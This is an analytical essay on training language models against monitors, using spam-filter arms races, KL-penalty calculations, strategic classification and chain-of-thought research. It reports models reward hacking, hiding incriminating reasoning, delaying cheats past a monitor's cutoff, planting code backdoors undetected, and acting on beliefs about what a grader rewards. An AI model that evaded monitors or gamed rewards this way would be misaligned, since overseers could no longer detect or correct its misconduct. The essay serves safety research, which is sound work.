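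The second term acts directly on the representation h. A linear probe calculates m = w·h + c, where w is a list of fixed weights and c is a constant, so the term adjusts the model's parameters to move h against the direction w. The probe's score can therefore fall while the cheat stays the same word for word. The nearest equivalent in email is poisoning, but poisoning changes the filter's weights, whereas this term changes the probe's inputs. In the experiments so far, such as Fel and colleagues' puzzles, probes have generally lost much more accuracy when gradients passed through them than when they only supplied a reward.

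### Three responses and a KL penalty

A small example shows how much can depend on the strength of the KL penalty. A coding model starts out answering honestly 80% of the time, cheating in ways the monitor detects 19.9% of the time, and cheating in ways the monitor misses 0.1% of the time. Honest answers earn an average reward of 0.6 because some fail. Detected cheats earn 0 and undetected ones earn 1.

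Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) to be the same for every response, where r is the reward after any penalty for flags. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and grows faster when β is small:

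| Response | Start | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.06 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 0.6 | 88% | 94% | 50% | 4% |
| Detected cheat | 19.9% | 0 | 12% | 0.06% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Undetected cheat | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% | 6% | 50% | 96% |

The ratio of undetected cheating to honesty is (0.001/0.8) · exp(0.4/β). It reaches 1 when

β = 0.4 / ln 800 ≈ 0.06

Undetected cheating is more common than honesty only below this value. The change is abrupt, as it was in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiment. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 takes the policy from 94% honest to 96% dishonest. The monitor flags fewer than one response in a thousand in both cases, so the change can't be detected by counting flags.

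At the start, this monitor catches 99.5% of all cheats, which is better than most of the detectors that researchers have trained against. Making undetected cheats even rarer would only slowly lower the β at which they overtake honest answers, because that threshold depends on the logarithm of how rare they are at the start. If they started out a thousand times rarer, at one response in a million, β could fall only to about 0.03 before they overtook honest answers. Closing the gap in reward would help much more. If honest answers also earned 1, they would stay 800 times as common as undetected cheats at every value of β.

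A developer can't calculate the threshold for a real model. The formula includes the starting probability of the cheats that the monitor misses, and to measure that probability, the developer would have to find those cheats some other way.

### Cheats that never turn up

The formula describes where training would settle if it took every possible response into account. Real training learns only from samples. The chance that 1,000 responses from the starting policy include no undetected cheat is

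0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If no sampled response contains an undetected cheat, training cannot reinforce undetected cheating, however high its reward would have been. If one response in a thousand is an undetected cheat, the chance of sampling none is 5% with 3,000 samples and practically zero with the 38,400 of Zhong's small run. But if the rate is one in a million, 38,400 samples have a 96% chance of containing none. These figures assume that the policy does not change during training. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviour the reward function evaluates.

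A spammer whose first 1,000 messages bounce knows that he has failed and tries something else. But when a policy has received a reward of 0.6 for honest answers and has never received 1, its updates contain no information that a higher-reward response exists.

Even a cheat that does turn up may become less likely at first. A simple policy could store one adjustable number for each of the three responses, with a higher number making that response more likely. The expected policy-gradient update to each number is the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward, which is 0.481 at the start. This update is 0.8 × 0.119, or about 0.095, for honesty and 0.001 × 0.519, or about 0.0005, for undetected cheating. The update for honesty is about 180 times as large because honesty comes up 800 times as often, so the share of undetected cheats initially shrinks although they earn the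 highest reward. A short run could therefore end with an honest model even if a longer run with the same settings could reinforce the cheating. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which studies how a policy's starting point affects its training, lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among its main ideas.

Chance can also make identical models turn out differently. Zhong trained the same model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and no two runs ended up quite alike. The untrained model always said it was Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Some of the trained versions claimed to be other models, and one claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. In this project the model chose its own reward after each answer, so its training constrained it less than training with a monitor and a set of tests would. Still, a single run in which a policy became honest, or learned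 to evade, is weak evidence of what the same recipe would do next time.

### Whether training can create an opponent with intent

The policy in the three-response example does not need to represent the monitor. A spammer, by contrast, knows there is a filter, and if he hears that it has changed, he can change his wording before any message bounces. Training would create this kind of opponent if the model came to represent its monitor and chose responses that it predicted would pass.

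Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in testing or a monitor in deployment. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should therefore give an even number, and answered 4.

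Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably measure this, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because some models recognised the set-up as a test, and one concluded that the stated preference was a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of generated articles, memos and transcripts. These described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward one style of code and its leadership wants the opposite. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate.

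They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. If G is the grader, D the opposing party and f the feature in question, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

The second party is included because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might adopt it innocently, inferring that users like it too. In early tests without an opposing party, the method couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please, even when the researchers had trained it to please someone in particular.

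Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

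They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
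| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result. The early model's low rates should be interpreted cautiously, because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the level before the extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This wouldn't explain the gap between the two copies, since both were trained on the same amount of it.

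The method also passed a check on models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had independently trained an open OpenAI model to exploit flaws in its rewards. That model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, in which Redwood thought the cheating was less firmly established.

The effect did not replicate in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which tested Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that all reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward-seekers.

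A reward-seeker is still not quite like a spammer. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seekers to include both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such a model has no reason to deceive a monitor it believes is accurate, though it may stay honest only while it believes this. A model with some other aim is closer to a spammer, because the monitor can stop it from getting something it wanted anyway. The o3 results establish that behaviour came to depend on beliefs about the grader, which would be true of either kind of model.

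Even the milder kind changes the numbers in the three-response example, where undetected cheating was rare because the model found it by accident. A model that can work out what the monitor looks for might choose undetected cheating deliberately. Suppose this raises the starting share of undetected cheats from 0.1% to 10% and lowers the share of detected ones to 10%. Undetected cheating then becomes more common than honesty when β falls below 0.19, instead of 0.06. At β = 0.1, undetected cheats now make up 87% of responses, whereas honest responses previously made up 94%. Such a model would also need far fewer samples to find a cheat that works.

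### Why reward-seeking might spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood study whether training makes a trait like this more common. They introduce a formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less frequent, and test it on several training set-ups and models. They aim to replace the mostly verbal arguments on the subject with quantities that people can compare and test.

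The simplest mathematical account of such pressures comes from evolutionary theory, where it is called the replicator equation. If a share p of responses has some trait, then

rate of change of p = p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Under this equation, the same trait can become less common early in training and more common later. In the original three-response example, cheats receive an average reward of only 0.005 at the start, because nearly all of them are caught, while honest answers receive 0.6, so cheating declines. But training removes detected cheats faster than undetected ones, which raises the average reward of the cheats that remain. Once more than 60% of them are undetected, cheating receives more reward than honesty and becomes more common. A developer who sees cheating decline early in a run therefore can't safely assume that it will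 keep declining.

The forum post *Physics of RL* uses an extended version of this equation to analyze when reward-seeking should win. It divides responses into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it relies on task-specific habits, and lets both kinds improve with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can win by earning more reward from the start, if the habits don't catch up in time, or by improving faster.

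Training on many tasks can favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful on all of them, while a trick for one task may be useless on the next. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 0.1% of responses and earns 0.4 more reward than the habits. By the replicator equation, reward-seeking takes about 17 units of time to reach half of all responses, and the habits may close the gap in reward before then. If the model trains on ten tasks at once, and training on each has a tenth as much effect on every other task, the time falls to about 9 units. In the post's own model, enough variety in training can make up for a very low starting share of reward-seeking.

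These conclusions depend on three assumptions. The post assumes that reward-seeking reasoning has an advantage on average, that it carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do, and that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't make reward-seeking on that task more effective. Its author calls the last assumption probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that the post's mathematical model leaves out the effort of learning. If reasoning about the grader helps only an AI that already has the skills for the task, it might be more effective for training to keep improving those skills. The author proposes testing the equations by building small AI models with known advantages and rates of transfer, and checking whether their training follows the equations.

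If variety does favour behaviour that works everywhere, good habits could spread the same way bad ones do. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, however, assumes that flawed rewards may select for some bad motivation whatever the developer does. It tentatively proposes preparing a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that if training reinforces cheating, the model is more likely to acquire that motivation than a desire for long-term power.

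## When training improves conduct and when it hides misconduct

A spammer could satisfy a filter by sending no spam, but then he would sell nothing. A policy has a better option, because honest work can both earn the task reward and satisfy the monitor. Students and job applicants assessed by an algorithm can similarly become better qualified or merely look better qualified. Researchers in strategic classification have studied when people do each, and much of their reasoning carries over to training.

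The spammer's side of the comparison appears in the work of Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Their attacker chooses an action v, gains R(v), and loses a fixed amount c if the defender flags it:

payoff = R(v) − c · (1 if flagged, 0 if not)

At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the attacker imitates normal users, but only in the kinds of action that benefit him most. He is an attacker by definition, so the defender can only try to recognise him. An AI developer can also try to make honest behaviour the better choice.

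### Paying to look better

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f. Contestant sees the rule and may then change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he chooses the y that maximises

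f(y) − c(x, y)

The person being classified gains 2 if a rejection becomes an acceptance, so he changes his features only if the change costs him less than 2. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model follows the same kind of rule.

Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.02. Parents will then buy up to 99 books. If the school requires 101 books, every family that owns at least two can qualify. If it requires 200, only families that started with more than 100 will buy enough to qualify. The school then gets the pupils it wanted, but some of their parents have to buy as many as 99 books just to meet the requirement.

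Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For general costs, they showed that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under another standard assumption, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that small changes can't improve.

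They also tested their rule on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a spammer loses a lot by removing a link or phone number and little by changing the number of words, and simulated how spammers would respond. Their rule was more accurate than a standard linear classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed losses were partly wrong.

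In this game, Jury is right when the verdict matches what Contestant was *before* he changed anything. If a child read all the new books and became a better student, the child would still count as unqualified. That makes sense for a mail provider, which doesn't expect to reform spammers, but less sense for AI training, where the developer wants the policy to change.

### When studying beats cheating

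Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider an evaluator who wants people to change in a particular way. A person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, only features such as exam marks:

Fᵢ = fᵢ( Σ αⱼᵢ · xⱼ )

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is a function that rises with effort but never at an increasing rate.

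In their main example, a teacher gives a test and homework. Studying helps with both, and the student can also cheat on the test or copy the homework. In the simplest case, every hour adds the same number of points:

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points | Grade if the test counts 50% | Grade if the test counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
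| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Dishonesty is the fastest way to raise either mark alone. But a dishonest student needs two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, to raise both marks as much as one hour of studying does. Studying is therefore the fastest way to do well on both. The teacher still has to weight the marks sensibly, because with these numbers studying raises the overall grade fastest only if neither mark counts for more than two-thirds of it.

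Now suppose that cheating and copying each earn 5 points an hour. The student can then match the marks from an hour of studying in only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour. If higher marks never lower the grade, no grading rule can make the student study, because the student can cheat and copy instead and use the time left over to raise the marks further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an evaluator can induce an action if and only if no mix of other actions produces features at least as good with less effort. If any reasonable rule can induce the action, a weighted sum of the features can too.

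Their evaluator knows how effort turns into marks, and their student finds the best strategy without trial and error. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. Its agents may not fully understand the rule, and they want to pass with reasonably high probability rather than get the highest possible score. A policy in training is more like these agents, since it usually starts with no information about the monitor and may gain nothing by looking more honest than it needs to.

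### Symptoms and causes

To reward improvement, an evaluator also has to know which changes are improvements. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy will improve applicants if contributing makes people better programmers. But if good programmers just tend to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without gaining any skill. The company would see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

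If Y is the quality that the evaluator cares about, the improvement due to a rule f is

I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. They prove that anyone who could always design rules that encourage improvement could also work out what causes what. Suppose one of two variables, A and B, directly influences the other. Let B be the quality to improve, and suppose people can freely change only A. If some rule improves B, then A influences B; if no rule does, then B influences A. Repeating this for each linked pair would reveal every direction of influence, which observational data alone usually can't. The proof assumes that there is always some way to improve an effect by changing its cause.

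Evaluators can still use symptoms. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that is based only on a symptom but still leads to improvement, because people find it easier to change the symptom and its cause together than to fake the symptom alone. For example, a school can test pupils on a sample of the syllabus if learning the subject is easier than getting the questions in advance.

When a monitor reads a model's reasoning, the effect of penalizing incriminating text depends on whether the model needs that text in order to cheat. If the model works out the cheat in writing, a penalty that removes the text may also remove the cheat. If it could cheat without writing anything down, the penalty may remove only the evidence. Developers can investigate this more easily than employers can, because they can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Zhou and Tao cite work from 2023 in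 which Lanham and colleagues did this by cutting reasoning short or corrupting it.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which studies cases where changing a feature can change the true outcome, describes the field as far from ready for real social settings, so the theory is still some way from practice even for people.

### The cheapest way to satisfy both

Applied to training, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result suggests that a model will learn good conduct when honest work, the counterpart of studying, is the easiest reachable way to score well on both the task and the monitor. If cheating on the task and hiding it from the monitor are together easier than honest work, the model will learn to do that instead.

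A policy doesn't have hours to spend, but the KL penalty provides a similar cost. In the three-response example, training multiplied each response's starting probability π₀(y) by a factor that grew with its reward r(y). This is the same as saying that the most common response will be the one with the highest

r(y) − β · ln(1/π₀(y))

The expression has the same form as Contestant's payoff, a reward minus a penalty for the change needed to get it. With β at 0.1, honest answers in that example scored 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.58, and undetected cheats scored 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The cheats had the higher reward but scored lower because they were so rare at the start. A response must also be "reachable", meaning that training has to sample it before it can reinforce it.

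**Hard tasks** make honest success rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is a correct honest solution, one in 1,000 is an undetected cheat, and both earn a reward of 1. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so cheats stay ten times as common as honest solutions at every value of β. A sample of 1,000 responses would also have a 90% chance of containing no honest solution, compared with a 37% chance of containing no undetected cheat.

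The experiments on probe penalties fit this pattern. Cheating almost disappeared in Fel and colleagues' puzzles, which the model could learn to solve honestly nearly every time, but only became less common in Wu and Tang's coding problems, which were much harder to solve honestly. The two experiments also used different models and monitors, so the difficulty of solving the tasks honestly may not be the only reason for the different results.

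**A faulty task reward** can give cheating as much reward as honest work, or more. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth. Zhou and Tao rewarded a coding model for passing one visible test and slightly penalized longer code. A program that just returned the expected answer passed the test and was usually short. Without a monitor, 98% of the trained model's programs passed the visible test and failed hidden ones, and none passed both. If the reward had also depended on the hidden tests, these programs would have received none, however they looked to a monitor.

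**A narrow monitor** makes misconduct easier to hide. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, gives the standard example of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks without saying so in its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a comment by Josh Levy, who pointed out that the monitor read the model's reasoning but not its commands or code edits. The researchers chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning alone, but it let the model avoid detection just by not mentioning the cheat. If the monitor had also read the code, honest work might have been easier than hiding the cheat.

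The same post describes an Anthropic experiment that varied what the monitor could read. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden security flaws, called backdoors, into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When a different monitor read the reasoning as well, it used its reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When it faced both monitors at once, reasoning no longer helped it plant backdoors undetected. The experiment shows that hiding became harder, but because training rewarded the backdoors directly, it couldn't show whether a model would choose an honest alternative if it had one.

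### Rewards for answers and rewards for reasoning

Penalties on written reasoning have sometimes taught models to hide their reasoning and sometimes not. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, try to predict which will happen before training starts. The post summarises their paper *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict: When can we safely optimize Chain-of-Thought?* They split the reward into two terms:

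R = R_output(answer) + R_reasoning(text)

A test that the code must pass belongs to the output term, and a penalty for reasoning about cheating belongs to the reasoning term. The output term shapes the computation that the model carries out in its reasoning, because only a suitable computation leads to a good answer. The reasoning term shapes only the words. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that the words describe the computation accurately at first, and ask whether they can continue to do so while both terms are high:

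| Class | What defines it | Example | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the computation that the output term rewards | A penalty for mentioning a cheat that earns the task reward | Reasoning becomes harder to monitor | Monitorability collapsed |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes the computation | A reward for writing in capital letters | No effect | Monitorability stayed high |
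| Aligned | Text that scores well makes the model carry out computations that improve its answers | A reward for sound steps in an argument | Reasoning becomes easier to monitor | Monitorability stayed high |

A reward can change a model's text a great deal without making it less informative. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still announce that it is going to hack the unit tests, so a monitor can still catch it.

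Kaufmann and colleagues tested the predictions in two environments, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its context. In one environment, the model had to plant a backdoor in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about backdoors. In the other, it had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. They trained with several pairs of rewards in each environment.

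Monitorability fell where the framework's classes predicted it would. The framework also predicts a rise for aligned rewards, but the post reports only that there was no drop. If the reasoning was already easy to monitor, there may have been little room for improvement.

In-conflict rewards were also significantly harder to optimise than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason openly, which takes a lot of training to overcome. This tendency may be why some earlier experiments found no hidden reasoning even though hiding it would have earned more reward. It also means that reasoning that stays readable through a short or gentle training run is weak evidence that it would stay readable through a longer one.

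An in-conflict reward can be unrelated to misconduct. In the coin task, one such reward penalized length, which led the model to use abbreviations that no longer made clear what it was tracking. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured a milder version of this effect in a 120-billion-parameter model. After 200 training steps that rewarded shorter reasoning, the model's monitorability on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as judged by another language model. A developer who trained only for efficiency could therefore make a monitor less useful without training against it.

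Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, had proposed a simpler rule. He thought it was fine to reward only a model's reasoning process or only its results, but not to mix the two. Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that some mixtures are safe.

### What the classes leave open

The class of a reward can depend on the model's abilities. A penalty for reasoning about cheating doesn't conflict with a reward for passing tests if the model can solve the problem honestly, because honest reasoning avoids the penalty and describes a computation that passes. If the problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, only cheating passes the tests, and the penalty conflicts with the reward. A training set usually contains both kinds of problem, and problems move from the second kind to the first as the model improves. To classify the reward in advance, a developer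 would have to know which problems the model will learn to solve honestly.

Even when two terms clearly conflict, the framework doesn't determine how the model resolves the conflict. The model might hide its reasoning and collect both rewards, or keep reasoning openly and lose some of one. Kaufmann and colleagues' observation about difficulty suggests the second outcome is common under weak pressure, but they don't give a threshold.

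The same reward can also produce different outcomes. One of Zhou and Tao's monitors stopped the model a quarter of the way through its reasoning and prompted it for an answer. Training penalised the model if this early answer matched its final one, because a model that copies the expected result can do so immediately. After three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the model cheated on 9%, 13% and 93% of its programs. Models trained this way had learned to begin with general remarks about planning, which delayed the cheat until after the monitor's cutoff.

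The framework also doesn't cover training that puts no reward on reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training against a monitor that sees only the model's answers can still make the reasoning misleading, in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. And because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

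Finally, the framework covers cases where the model does the important part of its thinking in writing. It doesn't apply to a probe on activations, or to a cheat simple enough for the model to carry out without writing anything down.

When training has hidden a model's reasoning, further training can bring some of it back. Anwar and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheats. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own output easier to predict:

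reward = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each sampled reasoning for the same task))

divided by the length of the output. Vague reasoning that would fit any program earns nothing, because the two terms are then equal. A further penalty discouraged the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, since it could otherwise have invented a private code. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Nearly two-thirds of the cheats still got through.

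This reward did not depend on the monitor's verdicts, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can work. Under "revelation", the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. Under "replacement", both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The reward favours neither. As before, which one occurs depends on what the original model already does and what training can easily reach, so making a model more open may or may not make it more honest.

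### The failures that remain

Pessimists accept that training against a monitor may remove some misconduct, but they argue that whatever remains will be the part the monitor can't detect. This argument goes back to Yudkowsky's warning.

The failures that remain after training are nearly always ones the monitor misses, since training either removes the cheats that the monitor flags or disguises them. Flags fall in both cases, as the example of the 1,000 coding answers showed, so training may or may not have made the model better, and the developer can no longer use this monitor to find out.

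How much that matters depends on which failures are hard to see. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes several writers who expect the hidden failures to be the worst ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a system's output, never on how the system produced it or on any technique for examining that process. Otherwise, he expects them to lose sight of the model's thinking where they most need to see it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, also objects to training on human approval of the output. In his view, this fixes some problems but rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to notice and to correct by trial and error.

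Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, describes a dilemma for developers who repeatedly correct a model using a judge that never changes. Strong correction will teach the model to fool the judge. If the correction is weak, other training may gradually move the model so far from good behaviour that weak corrections can't bring it back.

The post's author is more optimistic. He thinks the remaining failures are more likely to be modest ones that some other check would catch. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to do some hard tasks, and he thinks planning a catastrophe would probably be one of them. He describes these views as his best guess.

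The successful experiments with probe penalties can't settle the question. The researchers could tell that conduct had really improved because they could count cheats independently, for example with hidden tests or a log of opened files. The pessimists worry about misconduct that nobody can count this way. Bronson Schoen, commenting on the post, added that developers tend to treat a method as safe until somebody proves that it hides misconduct, and that the burden of proof should be reversed.

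Partly for this reason, the author is keener on using training to stop careless work and cheating on tests than to stop scheming. He writes that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

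## Which defences carry over

Security teams keep a beatable detector useful by retraining it, keeping its workings secret, running it alongside other detectors, and holding some checks in reserve. Each defence works differently when the detector monitors a model in training, because the developer controls both the model and the monitor, and the monitor's verdicts can change the model's weights.

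### Reactive and proactive arms races

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, distinguish two kinds of arms race. In a reactive race, a spammer studies the filter and changes "cheap" to "che4p". The filter's designer collects the new messages and retrains the filter to treat "che4p" as a sign of spam, and the spammer looks for another disguise. In a proactive race, the designer simulates likely attacks before releasing the filter, fixes the weaknesses they expose and repeats the process. The designer can't anticipate every attack this way, but each new one should take more time and skill.

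Image spam shows how hard it can be to tell which side won a reactive arms race. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into pictures to get past filters that read only text. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and with signatures of known spam pictures. Spammers then added random noise, which defeated both, and researchers trained classifiers on visual features instead. Image spam later declined, but Biggio and colleagues consider it debatable whether the filters were the reason, because the pictures also took longer to make and more bandwidth to send.

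An AI developer can run either a reactive or a proactive race. The reactive kind is harder than in email, because recipients report spam that gets through, but nobody reports a cheat that passed both the tests and the monitor. The proactive kind is easier, because a developer can make a disposable copy of the model, while a mail provider can't copy the spammers it faces. The developer can train the copy against the monitor, on tasks where a log or hidden test gives an independent count of the cheats, and repair the monitor before the real run. The copy may not learn to hide its cheats in the same ways as the final model, though, since even identical runs can turn out differently, as Zhong's did.

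### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when a reactive race ends. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Spam filters are performative because spammers write their messages to get past them.

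Let D(θ) be the data that arrive while a detector with parameters θ is in use, and let ℓ be its loss. Each retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

The race settles at a stable point, where retraining gives back the same detector. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a point if

ε · β / γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data move per unit of change in the detector, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss has around its minimum. They also showed that if any one of these conditions fails, retraining can go on forever.

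Suppose a filter estimates the number of sales phrases in a typical spam message, and spammers respond to an estimate of θ by using 10 − εθ phrases. If the loss is the squared error, β equals γ and the condition is simply that ε is below 1. These are the estimates over four rounds of retraining:

| Spammers' response | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (ε = 0.5) | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
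| Strong (ε = 1.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 9.1 |

The values in the first row approach 6.7, while those in the second swing more widely each time. The results of Dalvi and colleagues' filter also failed to settle, alternating between two levels.

The contest between attackers and a detector can stabilise at a point that is bad for the defender. Stability means only that no other detector would do better on the data now arriving. If spam became indistinguishable from ordinary mail, a filter that guessed at random could be stable.

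In training, the developer partly controls ε. A lower learning rate, a stronger KL penalty or fewer updates between refits should all make the policy respond less to each version of the monitor. But the theory also assumes that the data depend only on which detector is in use. A policy's weights retain the effects of earlier monitors, so reinstating an old probe doesn't undo the changes to the policy since then. The theory's curvature condition can hold for a simple probe, but generally not for a monitor that is a large neural network.

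### Refitting a probe or freezing it

Retraining a monitor may also have a drawback that retraining an email filter doesn't. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, is more worried about probes that developers refit during training, say every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. If a model learns to evade a frozen probe, researchers can probably fit a new one to the finished model. But if they keep refitting the probe and training against it, each new probe finds where the information has moved, and training moves the information again. Nanda expects this to put pressure on "the property of being probeable" and eventually leave nothing for a probe to find. He also expects refitting to make the training more effective, which would give developers a reason to do it.

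One commenter objected that if information has moved once to a place where a new probe can find it, it may keep moving to such places. Nanda answered that the pressure is much greater when the probes keep being refitted. He described his views as intuitions that researchers should test.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested training against probes on two models that complied with harmful requests and on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that sometimes lied under pressure. Gradients passed through the probes, which is the most direct way to train against them. With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero while the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. The reasoning model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single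 linear probe.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured how often a probe gave a bad example a higher score than a good one. For harmfulness, the rate was 85% to 90%, compared with 88% and 89% for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 98% to 99%, compared with 99%. In these runs, refitting worked better, as Nanda predicted, but the loss of monitoring he feared didn't happen.

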